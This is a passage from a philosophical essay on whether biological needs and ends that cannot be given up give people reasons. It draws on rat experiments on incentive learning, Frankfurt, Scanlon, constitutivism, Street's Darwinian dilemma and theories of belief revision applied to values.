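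The full rats pressed as much as the hungry ones, unless they had previously eaten the pellets on a full stomach, in which case they pressed less.

Lopez and colleagues found the same pattern with thirst. They gave 32 rats a flavoured drink, half of them when they were thirsty and half when they were not. All the rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. In the final test the lever again delivered nothing:

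| State when first given the drink | State in the test | Presses, compared with the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

The difference between the group at 107 per cent and the thirsty rats could have been due to chance. The reliable difference was between the last group and the other three. The rats worked less only if they were no longer thirsty and already knew what the drink was like in that state.

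In a further experiment, 36 rats tried one drink when thirsty and another when not, then learned to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. Once they had plenty of water, they cut back on whichever action had earned the drink they had tried when not thirsty. They had therefore learned something about that particular drink and connected it with the action that produced it.

Psychologists call this process incentive learning. In the earlier numerical example, a meal is worth 27 to an animal at level 4 and −3 at level 9. If the animal has eaten the meal only at level 4, it will keep working for it at level 9 as if it were still worth 27. Its goal won't adjust to its changed need until it tastes the food again.

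Even the desire to eat when hungry may be partly learned. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, describe a study in which hungry rat pups didn't look for food unless they had already eaten some while hungry. The same was true of thirsty pups and water. If this is right, a newborn rat needs food but has to learn the goal of finding it.

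### Why the two results differ

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, attribute the difference to two processes. An animal's response to a signal for food or salt depends on one process, which adjusts to a new need immediately. Its actions to get something depend on a second process, which uses the value the animal has learned to place on the result. Robinson and Berridge's rats were responding to a signal, while Balleine's were working for a result.

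The forum essay *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* suggests that timing may matter more. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as soon as the lever went back in. In the other experiments, the rat had to press a lever, walk to a food tray and open a flap. The essay proposes that the innate brain circuits that assign value to salt when an animal is short of sodium respond only to what the animal expects to happen almost immediately.

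Balleine's own experiment with rats provides some support for this. Rats that had never eaten the pellets while full kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they rarely opened the flap. Opening the flap is also an action, so Dickinson and Balleine's distinction doesn't obviously explain why the rats treated it differently. The smell of food near the flap might explain it, although a later experiment also found that incentive learning mattered more for distant results than for immediate ones.

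Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel ill only when he got close enough to see it.

The dispute matters because people pursue most of their goals over months or years. If needs can directly change an animal's goals only when the result is seconds away, they can affect whether someone trains as a nurse or saves for a house only through what that person has learned. Two people with the same needs but different experiences could therefore end up with different goals.

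### When the set point moves

Some set points move, although Keramati and Gutkin assume that they stay fixed. Someone whose temperature reaches 38 °C on a hot day wants shade, but someone whose temperature is 38 °C and rising because of an infection may shiver and want a blanket. The infection has temporarily raised her set point, the temperature that her body defends.

Hibernation involves a much larger change. A ground squirrel's temperature is about 37 °C when it is active and may fall to within a few degrees of freezing while it hibernates, which would be an emergency in summer. The squirrel still regulates its temperature during hibernation and can produce heat if it gets too cold.

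These changes are compatible with a biological base. Fever helps the body fight infection, and hibernation saves energy when food is scarce, so both could serve a more stable need to survive. But the base would then be survival rather than a particular temperature, and survival has no set point in the theory. It would also be harder to say what the base requires at any given time, because a hibernating animal needs different temperatures in summer and winter to survive, and we have to study the animal to find out what they are.

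Rich food can affect behavior the way a change in the set point would. To explain why people overeat it, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to its reward that doesn't depend on hunger. In the earlier example, a meal was worth −3 to an animal at level 9. If the meal is delicious enough for a bonus of 6, it is worth 3, and the animal eats it. With this food, the animal behaves exactly as if its set point had risen from 10 to 11.

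Keramati and Gutkin treat this as a malfunction, since the animal's real set point is still 10. Some researchers doubt that body weight has a set point. They think it settles where the influences that raise it balance those that lower it, as a lake's level depends on how much water flows in and out. Keramati and Gutkin reply that we can describe such a balance mathematically as a set point. That is true, but it doesn't make the balance a base. If someone's weight settles higher because she has moved next door to a bakery, her new weight is partly a result of how she lives.

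Experience can also change an appetite that comes from a need. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that adult rats had less appetite for salt after one day of drinking very salty water. A day of dehydration or salty food did not have this effect. The rats still needed sodium as much as other rats, but were less inclined to seek it.

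### Goals that outlive the needs behind them

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought the link between needs and adult goals was mostly historical. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, Allport (1937) argued that motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, as a tree grows from a seed that no longer keeps it alive. He was replying to contemporaries who tended to trace every motive to a few instincts, explaining a musician's devotion to music, for example, as self-assertion or disguised sexual desire.

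One of his examples is a man who went to sea to earn a living and later became a rich banker. He no longer needs the wages, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a student who takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life. A third is a woman who looks after an unwanted baby because she fears what the neighbours will say. She comes to love the child so much that she later puts up with their criticism for indulging him.

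These stories are believable, but they don't rule out other explanations. The banker might miss the company on board, and perhaps company is itself a need. Allport also cites experiments, though some of them are about habits. In one, an experimenter irritated rats' ears with a chemical. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often. This was a persistent habit, and there is no reason to think it involved a new goal.

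*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a recent review of how things become rewarding, provides better evidence. The reward function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Rigoli asks whether it includes only things that evolution has made attractive, such as food, or also things that people and animals learn to want for their own sake.

Rigoli relies particularly on an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a visual signal came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats averse to sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that made them ill. When the rats could later press a lever that produced the signal but no sugar, they pressed it. If they had valued the signal only as a way of getting sugar, they should have had no interest in the lever, so Rigoli concludes that the signal had become rewarding in itself.

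He also describes experiments with a longer chain, in which animals learned that a light signalled food and then that a tone signalled the light. When the experimenters made the food unattractive, the animals stopped responding to the light but continued to respond to the tone. Nobody has yet tested whether animals in this situation would work to hear the tone, so it is too early to say that the tone had become a goal.

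Parkinson's experiment supports a psychological claim that Schmidtz's argument depends on, that something can begin as a means and become a final end. It supports only a modest version of the claim, since a rat pressing a lever to see a light is very different from Kate's devotion to surgery. But it shows that a goal can survive the loss of the reward that produced it, under conditions where a hidden desire for that reward is an unlikely explanation.

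Some goals may never have come from bodily needs. Rigoli cites evidence that very young children seek bonds with adults, help other people and explore new things even when curiosity brings them no other benefit. He also thinks people adopt goals by imitating others. If a girl takes up chess because her older brother loves it, an innate interest in other people may partly explain her goal, but it doesn't explain why she plays chess rather than the violin.

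Someone who thinks needs are the foundation of other goals could correctly reply that the light became attractive only because it once signalled food. But this explains how the goal arose, and a person who wants to know what sustains her goals now would need a different explanation.

### Acting against a need

In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland. They wanted the British government to treat them as political prisoners. They lived for between 46 and 73 days without food and could have eaten at any time.

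The hunger strikers still needed food, and if they hadn't, refusing it would have put no pressure on the government. They also kept drinking water, without which they would have died much sooner. Their bodies limited how and for how long they could protest, but not what they protested about.

A defender of the biological base might say that some other need, such as dignity or the respect of their comrades, outweighed the strikers' hunger. The psychologist Abraham Maslow did count belonging and self-esteem as human needs. But on his theory, as Rigoli describes it, people pursue such needs only after meeting more basic ones such as food, whereas the strikers went hungry to pursue them.

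We could drop the ranking and say that dignity has its own set point, and that the prisoners were further from it than from their set point for food. But the only way to measure how far a prisoner is from his set point for dignity is to see what he will give up for it. If we can add a need whenever someone does something surprising, the theory will fit any possible action, so we can't use it to predict what people will do.

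Few people would do what the prisoners did, and many hunger strikes end before anyone dies. The strikes show that a basic need can stop determining what someone does, but they don't show that this happens easily.

### How much needs settle

The most stable part of the base is what any human body needs to survive, such as water, food and a tolerable temperature. The levels the body defends are less stable, since a fever can change one for a few days and hibernation for a season. Particular appetites can change even faster. The rats began to want salt within a day, and an animal's desire for a particular food can be out of date by the next meal.

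Biological needs determine more of a person's other goals when they are unmet. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a meal is highly rewarding to a very hungry animal but gives little or no reward to one near its set point. People are probably similar. Someone who hasn't drunk anything for two days will think about little except water, and nearly everything she does will be a means of getting it. Once she has drunk enough, thirst no longer determines her other goals.

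For people who can usually meet their biological needs, those needs mainly limit which plans are workable. They rule out some plans, such as crossing a desert without water, and make others hard to sustain, such as working nights for years. They also influence which goals people are likely to adopt, but people who meet the same needs can still have very different goals, as a monk and a banker do. Even the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who traces human values to universal requirements, counts biological needs as only one of several sources.

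We therefore can't use needs to decide between rival sets of values when both allow people to stay alive. The doctor and the guard need the same amount of sleep and about the same amount of food, and both can get enough without changing their minds about prisoners. We can't use the avoidance of pain to decide either, though it looks more promising because the guard hates his own pain as much as anyone does. His biology gives him a strong motive to avoid being hurt himself, and he can act on it every day without caring whether the prisoners are in pain.

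## Whether an end one cannot give up is thereby a reason

The guard can't stop hating his own pain, which explains why he avoids it. Whether this hatred also gives him a reason to avoid it is a separate question, because a reason has to count in favour of an action, and something can move a person to act without counting in favour of it.

David Hume pointed to a gap of this kind in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morals start with claims about what is the case and then, without comment, begin making claims about what ought to be the case. He thought they should explain how they got from one to the other. Here is an example of the step he had in mind:

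1. This man cannot stop wanting heroin.
2. So he has a reason to take heroin.

The conclusion doesn't follow unless we add a premise, such as "people have a reason to pursue any end they can't give up". That premise may be defensible, but it is itself a claim about reasons, so it needs more support than the fact that the man's desire is fixed.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore offered a test for claims that "good" means the same as some ordinary descriptive word. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but it seems to be a real question. Similarly, a woman who knows she can't stop wanting something can still wonder whether it is worth having. Moore's test shows less than he hoped, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. People could once sensibly ask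 whether water was H₂O, and it is. So someone could still argue that having a reason just is having a fixed end of some kind, but they would need more than the meanings of the words to establish it.

Harry Frankfurt describes an unwilling addict who craves a drug, wishes he didn't, and takes it anyway. Frankfurt compares a desire like this to a tyrant, who can be impossible to resist without having any legitimate authority.

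Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes two ways to imagine the addict. He may feel a bare urge to take the drug but see no reason to take it. Or the pleasure and relief may keep striking him as reasons to take it, even though he has judged that they aren't good ones. Scanlon thinks the second case is much more common.

In neither version is the fixity of the craving a reason to satisfy it. A bare urge is not a reason to do anything. Relief might be a reason, but only because withdrawal hurts, and that is equally a reason to take a medicine that ends the craving. The addict would have the same reason to end the craving if it hurt just as much but were easy to get rid of. So the premise about ends that people can't give up is too broad, and anyone who wants to argue from an end's fixity to its authority has to narrow it.

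### Love and consent

Frankfurt limits the claim that an end one cannot give up is thereby a reason to ends that the person also accepts wholeheartedly. A father who can't help loving his children, and has no wish to be different, does not feel that his love rules him against his will. Frankfurt says that authority over a person's will, like political authority, can be legitimate only through the will of the governed. Once the father has accepted his love, he has no higher authority to consult, so Frankfurt thinks it is inappropriate to demand further reasons.

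Frankfurt compares his argument to one of Descartes's. Descartes couldn't help believing whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly, but he did not trust these beliefs until he had argued that God would not have made him so defective that they misled him. Frankfurt wants people to have a similar confidence in what they can't help caring about. But Descartes was trying to show that his unavoidable beliefs were true, while Frankfurt denies that anything is important in itself, so there is nothing for unavoidable cares to be right about.

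Frankfurt said in an early article that a person can end the series of questions about her desires by identifying decisively with one of them, which means deciding that no further question remains. Piper objects in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that people can't simply decide this. Someone may stop asking because she lacks the stamina to continue, and stopping for that reason gives no authority to the desire she stops at.

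Frankfurt's later view avoids this objection, because he no longer treats acceptance as a decision. The wholehearted lover can't help being wholehearted. But then her acceptance is one more fact about what she can't help, and we still need a premise to get from that fact to a reason. The comparison with politics also counts against him, since a government would not become legitimate by making its citizens approve of it. If the drug itself removed an addict's wish to quit, he might accept his craving as completely as the father accepts his love.

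Frankfurt could reply that a contented addict makes no mistake unless he misunderstands the drug or his addiction conflicts with something else he loves. This reply is consistent, but it means that an end has authority over someone just because he has no objection to it.

Christine Korsgaard asks for more than this. Her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, are about what gives moral concepts the right to give us laws. She says the question can become urgent when morality demands something hard, such as taking on a grave responsibility we feel unequal to. Someone in that position may already know that she cares, and want to know whether she should act on it. In *Morality and the Logic of Caring* (2006), her comment on Frankfurt's lectures, Korsgaard argues that the logic of caring commits a person to values she shares with others, and so to morality, even if she doesn't care about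 morality.

Frankfurt replies to arguments of this type in his lectures. He doubts that immorality is a mistake in reasoning, because we respond differently to wrongdoers than to people who reason badly. He also thinks that a proof that we must be moral would relieve us of responsibility, since accepting a proof reveals nothing about our character. The first point is weaker than it looks, because someone can be both cruel and inconsistent, and we may mind the cruelty more.

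Scanlon argues that Frankfurt has the relation between necessity and reasons the wrong way round. Someone wondering whether to jump from a moving car can't honestly conclude that broken bones don't count against it, because the reasons are so clear. Scanlon thinks what Frankfurt calls volitional necessity is often like this. The father finds that he has to help his child because the child's need strikes him as a compelling reason.

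In one of Frankfurt's own examples, from a novel by Trollope, Lord Fawn plans to question an estate steward about his fiancée's behaviour but finds that he can't go through with it. According to Scanlon, the idea of discussing something so intimate with a coarse man of low class strikes Fawn as a compelling reason not to. But Fawn's revulsion may be mostly snobbery, in which case what he takes to be a strong reason is a poor one. A sense of necessity shows what a person takes to be a reason, but he can be mistaken about whether it is one.

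Frankfurt also says that someone who betrays what he loves betrays himself. Scanlon finds this a little too self-referential. If I betrayed the person I love, he thinks, it would be devastating because I had betrayed her. Frankfurt could answer that a neighbour's children matter just as much as a father's own, so only the father's love explains why he has special reasons to help his own. Scanlon agrees that people can betray only someone they love, and that whom they love is contingent, but he thinks that the authority of love comes from its object. If he is right, a father who stopped loving his children would still have reasons to help them.

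### Aims that come with being an agent

Korsgaard and J. David Velleman start from what anyone must aim at to act at all. For Korsgaard, acting is a way of making oneself into a unified agent. For Velleman, someone who acts is trying to do what makes sense to her. A woman who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she came will usually stop until she remembers, because she can't make sense of going on. Philosophers call this approach constitutivism because it derives norms from aims that are part of what agency is. If everyone who acts has such an aim, no one can escape the norm by saying she doesn't care about it.

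David Enoch objected in 2006 that agency might be like chess. The rules of chess determine which move is correct, but they give a player a reason to make that move only if she has a reason to play. Enoch imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that agents must have, and who asks why she should be an agent. If she needs a reason to be one, the aim of agency can't be the source of all reasons.

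Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess because people who play chess, or do anything else intentionally, are already acting as agents. A player can also stop playing to think about whether chess is worthwhile, but nobody can stop being an agent to think about whether agency is, because thinking about what to do is something agents do. A shmagent who really asked for a reason would therefore be an agent, and if she only made the right noises, like a parrot, she would not be asking a question that needed an answer.

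Enoch then imagined someone who can't leave the game but plays under protest, without accepting its aim. Ferrero considers a woman who plays chess at gunpoint. If she makes only legal moves but aims just to stay alive, she is pretending to play. But a person can't merely pretend to be an agent, because pretending is itself an intentional action.

Ferrero accepts that this doesn't guarantee anyone a reason to be an agent. He shows only that people have to use the standards of agency to answer whether they have such a reason.

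Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, defends constitutivism but thinks talk of inescapability is a mistake. Agency is easy to escape, for example by falling asleep. A man can leave his office only by doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office a prison. Silverstein also notes, following Enoch, that questions about reasons usually lose their point when someone has no alternative, such as whether a man who is falling from a great height should be falling.

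Silverstein argues instead that only a being who can act for reasons can have any. So the norms of agency already apply to any agent who asks Enoch's question, and no reasons apply to anything that isn't an agent. Those norms could even require someone to stop being an agent and still keep their authority, as when a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades.

This is a better defence than Ferrero's, though it depends on the disputed claim that creatures such as squirrels have no reasons. It also makes fixity irrelevant. On this account, the norms of agency have authority because of what reasons are, whether or not anyone could escape them.

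Some critics suspect constitutivists of using "agent" in two senses. Everyone may be an agent in a thin sense, while the interesting norms follow only from a richer one. *Nature, Agency, and the Nature of Agency* notes that this criticism can defeat particular constitutivist arguments but leaves open whether someone will find a better one.

Walden (2011), in *One and the Same Reason*, tries to derive specific norms as well as very general ones. The general norms apply to any being that reasons, and the more specific ones come from the way human beings must cooperate and negotiate to be agents. Walden also thinks that reflection must have no fixed limits. If people could check their attitudes only against a fixed set of further attitudes, they would have nothing left to ask once everything fitted, and different people could reach different answers. On this view, someone can always ask whether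 an inclination gives her a reason, however fixed it is.

Even if constitutivism succeeds, it does little to support our biological ends. Agents need not aim to survive, since the soldier with the grenade and the hunger strikers in the Maze prison were still agents. The guard may also make perfect sense to himself when he humiliates a prisoner.

### What pain is like

Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit think that agony gives people a reason to avoid it because of what it is like. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he hates the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought the man had a strong reason to avoid the agony all along, even though he had no desire to.

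The opposite case is a man who can't stop wanting to touch every lamp-post he passes, although touching them brings him neither pleasure nor relief. His end is fixed but seems to give him no reason to touch them. Together, the two cases suggest that reasons depend on how an experience feels, not on whether people can stop caring about it.

Nagel also argued that pain is bad from other people's point of view, not only the sufferer's. If the way my headache feels gives me a reason to want it to stop, it would be strange to think that its stopping doesn't matter at all from anyone else's point of view. If Nagel is right, the guard has a reason to care about his prisoners' pain, though his biology doesn't make him care. He could still reply that each person's pain gives reasons only to that person. Nagel's argument makes this reply look arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the guard is contradicting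 himself.

The argument from pain seems to lead back to modest foundationalism about judgments, since anyone who uses it has to trust her judgment that agony is worth avoiding.

A defender could point out that a baby or a dog in agony seems to have something bad happening to it even if it makes no judgment about the pain. But someone who appeals to the badness of pain to justify another value, such as kindness, relies on her own judgment, and she could be mistaken about how bad a pain is or how much it matters compared with other things. The argument therefore supports a foundation that rests on what pain is like rather than on our inability to stop hating it.

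### Evolution and the reliability of values

Biology explains why people hate pain and want to live. Some philosophers think explanations of this kind should make us trust our values less. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs her argument at realists, who think that value doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
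2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the truth about value or that it is related.
3. If it is unrelated, people's values are probably mostly mistaken.
4. If it is related, the most obvious explanation is that recognising the truth about value helped our ancestors to reproduce.
5. But there is a better scientific explanation that doesn't mention such truths.

Street supports the first step by asking why people count helping their children as a reason for doing something and not against it. Creatures that judged the other way would have left few descendants. She thinks selection influenced these judgments indirectly. It shaped basic tendencies, such as a bird's pull towards feeding its chicks, and in humans such tendencies then shaped reflective judgments. If people had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another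 man's children. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

For the third step, Street compares a realist who sees no connection between natural selection and the truth about values to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide the course. He would arrive only by luck. A critic could say that people can correct their values through reflection. Street replies that they can assess some of their values only by relying on other values, and if nearly all of them are mistaken, this is like cleaning something with dirty tools.

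The fourth step includes Parfit's suggestion that humans may have evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street thinks another explanation is better. Judging that one should return a favour makes people return favours, much as a reflex makes them pull their hand away from a hot surface, and returning favours helped our ancestors to reproduce. This explanation is simpler because it works whether or not the judgment is true.

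If the argument succeeds, realists have to accept either a poor scientific explanation or the conclusion that most of our values are probably mistaken. Street isn't a realist, so she doesn't face this choice.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a course handout, describes a common reply. If the argument worked, it would also show that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes, which many people find absurd. The reply gives realists grounds for thinking the argument goes wrong somewhere, but doesn't show where.

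Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that the dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. He takes a normative claim and considers what follows if it is true and if it is false. The approach works well for the claim that pain is bad. If the claim is true, then by making injuries painful, selection made them bad in the way we now believe they are, so we didn't need luck to get this right. If it is false, we are mistaken about pain, and a realist should want to say so.

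Street argues that realists can't make an exception for pain. A sensation is painful partly because the sufferer wants it to stop. If the sensation is bad because of that reaction, its badness depends on an attitude, which realists deny. If it is bad regardless, it would be a remarkable coincidence that creatures evolved to recoil from exactly the sensations that are bad.

But Nagel and Parfit can accept that an experience is painful partly because the sufferer dislikes it. They only have to deny that its badness depends on what she or anyone else believes or judges about it. This is still realism in a reasonable sense. It also fits the case of the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, since his pain is bad because he will hate it when it comes.

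Peter Singer uses evolution more selectively. Many people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people but would refuse to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, asks why such a reaction should have any authority if it is left over from our evolutionary history. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Our ancestors could harm one another by hitting or pushing, but not by operating switches.
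2. So people evolved a strong aversion to the first kind of harm but not the second.
3. It makes no moral difference how long a method of harming people has existed.
4. So the aversion to pushing is not a good reason to think that pushing is worse.

In a newspaper column, *Should We Trust Our Moral Intuitions* (2007), Singer adds that killing people with bombs is no better than clubbing them to death, and that one death is surely a lesser tragedy than five. These claims are plausible, but they are moral judgments too, and he needs a reason to exempt them. He later argued that the principle that everyone's good matters equally can't be a product of natural selection, since people who accepted it would have helped strangers even when this disadvantaged them and their families. But we can't apply this principle until we know what is good for people, and there is an obvious evolutionary explanation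 for our belief that pleasure is good and pain is bad. So Singer also needs a reply to Street about pain.

If evolutionary explanations undermine values at all, survival and concern for one's own family are more vulnerable than most, and than impartial concern for strangers, because we can clearly see how they helped our ancestors reproduce. But a value isn't safer just because it comes from culture, since the guard's training was no more likely than natural selection to lead him to the truth. Of the biologically given cases, pain best survives the argument, because its badness can lie in the experience itself.

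None of this troubles Frankfurt, who doesn't think that people's love of life tracks anything independent of them.

### How deprivation shapes preferences

Poverty and oppression can also give people ends they did not choose and would find hard to give up. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call these changed desires adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen applied the idea to deprived people who come to expect very little. He cited a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said their health was poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were a notably deprived group.

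Suppose a woman grew up where girls didn't go to school, and now has no wish to learn to read. If she is wholehearted about this, understands what reading would offer her, and loves nothing that conflicts with her indifference, Frankfurt has no grounds to criticise her. Wiggins's account of needs does better here, because what she needs doesn't depend on what she wants.

A preference isn't suspect merely because it arose from a lack of options. A footballer who loses a leg, for example, may take up chess and come to love it. One difference is that chess gives him something he can appreciate for himself, while the woman's indifference may only protect her from disappointment. It would help to know whether she would still be indifferent if she had the chance to learn and knew how her indifference arose. Even this test isn't conclusive, because long deprivation may have left her unable to imagine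 the alternative.

In the woman's case, as in Street's argument, we can explain a value without assuming that it is correct. But we can often compare a deprived person with others who had more options, whereas we can't meet human beings whom natural selection did not shape. Adaptive preferences are therefore easier to detect and correct, at least in principle.

### When fixity matters

Of the three, only Frankfurt argues that a person's particular ends have authority partly because she cannot give them up, and even he requires her to accept them. Ferrero gives fixity a role only for the aims of agency, which are too general to include survival. Neither Silverstein's defence nor the argument from pain depends on fixity.

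Fixity can still affect what a person should do. Telling the addict to stop craving the drug is useless, but telling him to avoid his dealer, give his money to his sister and ask a doctor about treatment can help. His health, his family and the pain of withdrawal give him reasons to do these things. The fixity of his craving affects which plans are likely to work, much as a bad knee affects how someone should travel without giving her a reason to go anywhere.

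## How a revision spreads through a system of values

People often change their values because they learn a new fact. Someone who gives up one value may have to give up others that depended on it, and how far the change spreads depends on how her values support one another. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied in detail how such changes spread among beliefs, a subject called belief revision, and much of what they found also applies to values.

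### Keeping a record of reasons

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) compares two approaches to revising beliefs. On the foundations approach, a person keeps a belief only while she has a satisfactory reason for it, and her reasons must lead back to basic beliefs without going in a circle. On the coherence approach, she keeps a belief as long as it fits with her other beliefs, however she acquired it, and changes as little as possible when she learns something new. These are rules for changing one's mind, so they differ slightly from foundationalism and coherentism, which are about what justifies a belief or value at a given time.

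In 1979 Doyle built a computer program that is the standard example of the foundations approach. He called this kind of program a reason maintenance system. It stores items (beliefs, desires or rules) together with the reasons for them. Each reason lists what the system must already accept, what it must not accept, and what it should accept as a result. For example, the system might have a reason to accept "the shop is open" if it accepts "today is Tuesday" and does not accept "today is a public holiday". If it later accepts that today is a public holiday, it withdraws the conclusion. An item is basic if the system has an unconditional reason to accept it.

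After every change, the program looks for a set of items that satisfies all the recorded reasons and in which each item has a noncircular argument for it. There may be more than one such set. If the only recorded reasons are "accept A unless you accept B" and "accept B unless you accept A", the program can accept either A or B. Doyle designed it to stay as close as possible to what it accepted before.

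### The running club

Suppose a woman values her health, and values exercise because she believes it keeps her healthy. She runs with a club for the exercise. She values her friendships there because they keep her running, and she also values running because she sees her friends. Her reasons are as follows:

1. Health is worth having, whatever else is.
2. Health supports exercise, because exercise improves health.
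3. Exercise supports running with the club.
4. Running with the club supports the friendships.
5. The friendships support running with the club.

Then a hypothetical medical finding convinces her that exercise does nothing for health. On the foundations approach, she gives up exercise, because her only reason for it is gone. Running and the friendships still support each other, but no argument now connects either to health, so she has to give up both.

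Gilbert Harman defended the coherence approach in *Change in View* (1986). He held that a person should give up a belief only if she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. If we apply his rule to values, the woman stops valuing exercise because she now believes her reason for it is no good. She keeps her other values, much as Neurath's sailors leave the other planks in place when they remove one. Valuing her friends still gives her a reason to run, and valuing running still gives her a reason to keep up with her friends.

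Now suppose that the friendships also have support of their own, because she enjoys these people's company. On the foundations approach, the friendships survive the finding, and running survives because they support it:

| | What she keeps on the foundations approach | What she keeps on the coherence approach |
|---|---|---|
| Friendships supported only by running | health | health, running, friendships |
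| Friendships also supported by enjoyment | health, running, friendships | health, running, friendships |

The foundations approach seems absurd in the first case, since nobody should drop her friends because of a medical finding. But this may be because it is hard to imagine a friendship with no support of its own. Suppose a committee holds an annual dinner to raise money for a village school. The school closes, but the dinner continues because it now pays the committee's expenses, and the committee continues because someone has to organise the dinner. Unless the members enjoy the dinner or the meetings, it seems right to end both. The foundations approach gives this result, while Harman's rule seems to let both go on forever. The foundations approach would also reject Schmidtz's loop, in which Kate lives for surgery and has to stay alive to practise it, unless something in the loop had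 outside support.

On the coherence approach, giving up one item sometimes requires giving up others. Hansson argues in *Coherentist Contraction* that if someone's beliefs are coherent before he gives one up, they should still be coherent afterwards. His example is a man who believes that he posted a letter and that a colleague has read it. If he stopped believing that he had posted it, it would be odd to go on believing that the colleague had read it. Similarly, if the woman owns a heart-rate monitor that she values only for exercise, she should stop valuing it when she gives up exercise, even though continuing to value it would be a smaller change.

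### When people forget their reasons

Harman's main argument against the foundations approach is that people forget most of their reasons, so they would lose most of their beliefs if they had to give up every one whose justification they had forgotten. According to Feldman's (1989) review of Harman's book, Harman thinks people can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try to, because this would clutter their minds.

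Feldman replies that people often get a new justification for a belief after losing the old one. He no longer knows how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knows that he is usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody has corrected him lately. He thinks he would not be justified in believing that next Sunday will be sunny if he had no forecast and no general reason to trust that belief.

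This reply works less well for values. A man who has forgotten why he supports a charity can tell himself that he usually chooses charities carefully, but he can check that record only against other value judgments. If he must give up every value whose reasons he has forgotten and can't replace, he may lose a lot.

Harman also appealed to experiments in which people kept beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was worthless. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The experimenters asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them false reports of how well they had done. Later they explained that the reports had been random. Participants accepted this, but the false reports continued to affect how they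 rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future. When the experimenters also explained how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them, the mistaken impressions mostly disappeared.

Harman concluded that people do not keep track of what their beliefs rest on, and that participants who had lost track could be rational in keeping their beliefs. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more common judgment that this is irrational, and offers a different explanation of the experiments. Another possible explanation is that the reports led people to find further evidence. A student who heard that she had done well might have remembered other times when she had understood people. She would still have those memories after learning that the report was false, so even a reason maintenance system might keep her belief.

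The experiments show that people don't reliably follow the foundations approach, but they leave open whether people should. Harman's rule would also have required participants to drop their impression if they knew it came from the false report. The results are about beliefs, but values can persist in a similar way. The rats in Parkinson's experiment, for example, still worked to see a signal after the sugar water it had predicted became repellent to them.

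In *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, Millgram (1991) examines a pattern of argument he finds in Harman's book, which rejects one method of revising beliefs as too hard and concludes that the rival method must be the rational one. This inference is risky because the rival may be hard too. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that, on a standard assumption, no efficient method always finds the most coherent set, which suggests that the rival is often hard.

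### Entrenchment

The rule "change as little as possible" doesn't always settle what to give up. If someone discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true, giving up either one could be an equally small change. Peter Gärdenfors proposed that she should give up the less entrenched belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), a belief is more entrenched if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation. We can think of a value's entrenchment as how reluctant a person is to give it up when she has to give up something.

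Gärdenfors and David Makinson also gave a rule for what else a person loses when she gives up a claim p. She keeps another claim she accepted, q, only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

The rule mentions "p or q" because, in the theory, someone who gives up p always keeps "if p, then q" for every q that she accepted before. She therefore keeps q exactly when she keeps "p or q". If she keeps "p or q", then q follows whether p is true or false. She can't keep q without "p or q", because q entails it.

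In an example from Gärdenfors that Doyle discusses, Oscar wears his hat when it rains. If rain is his only reason to wear it and we stop believing that it is raining, we should also stop believing that he is wearing his hat. If he wears it in dry weather too, "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat" is more entrenched than "it is raining", and we keep the belief about the hat.

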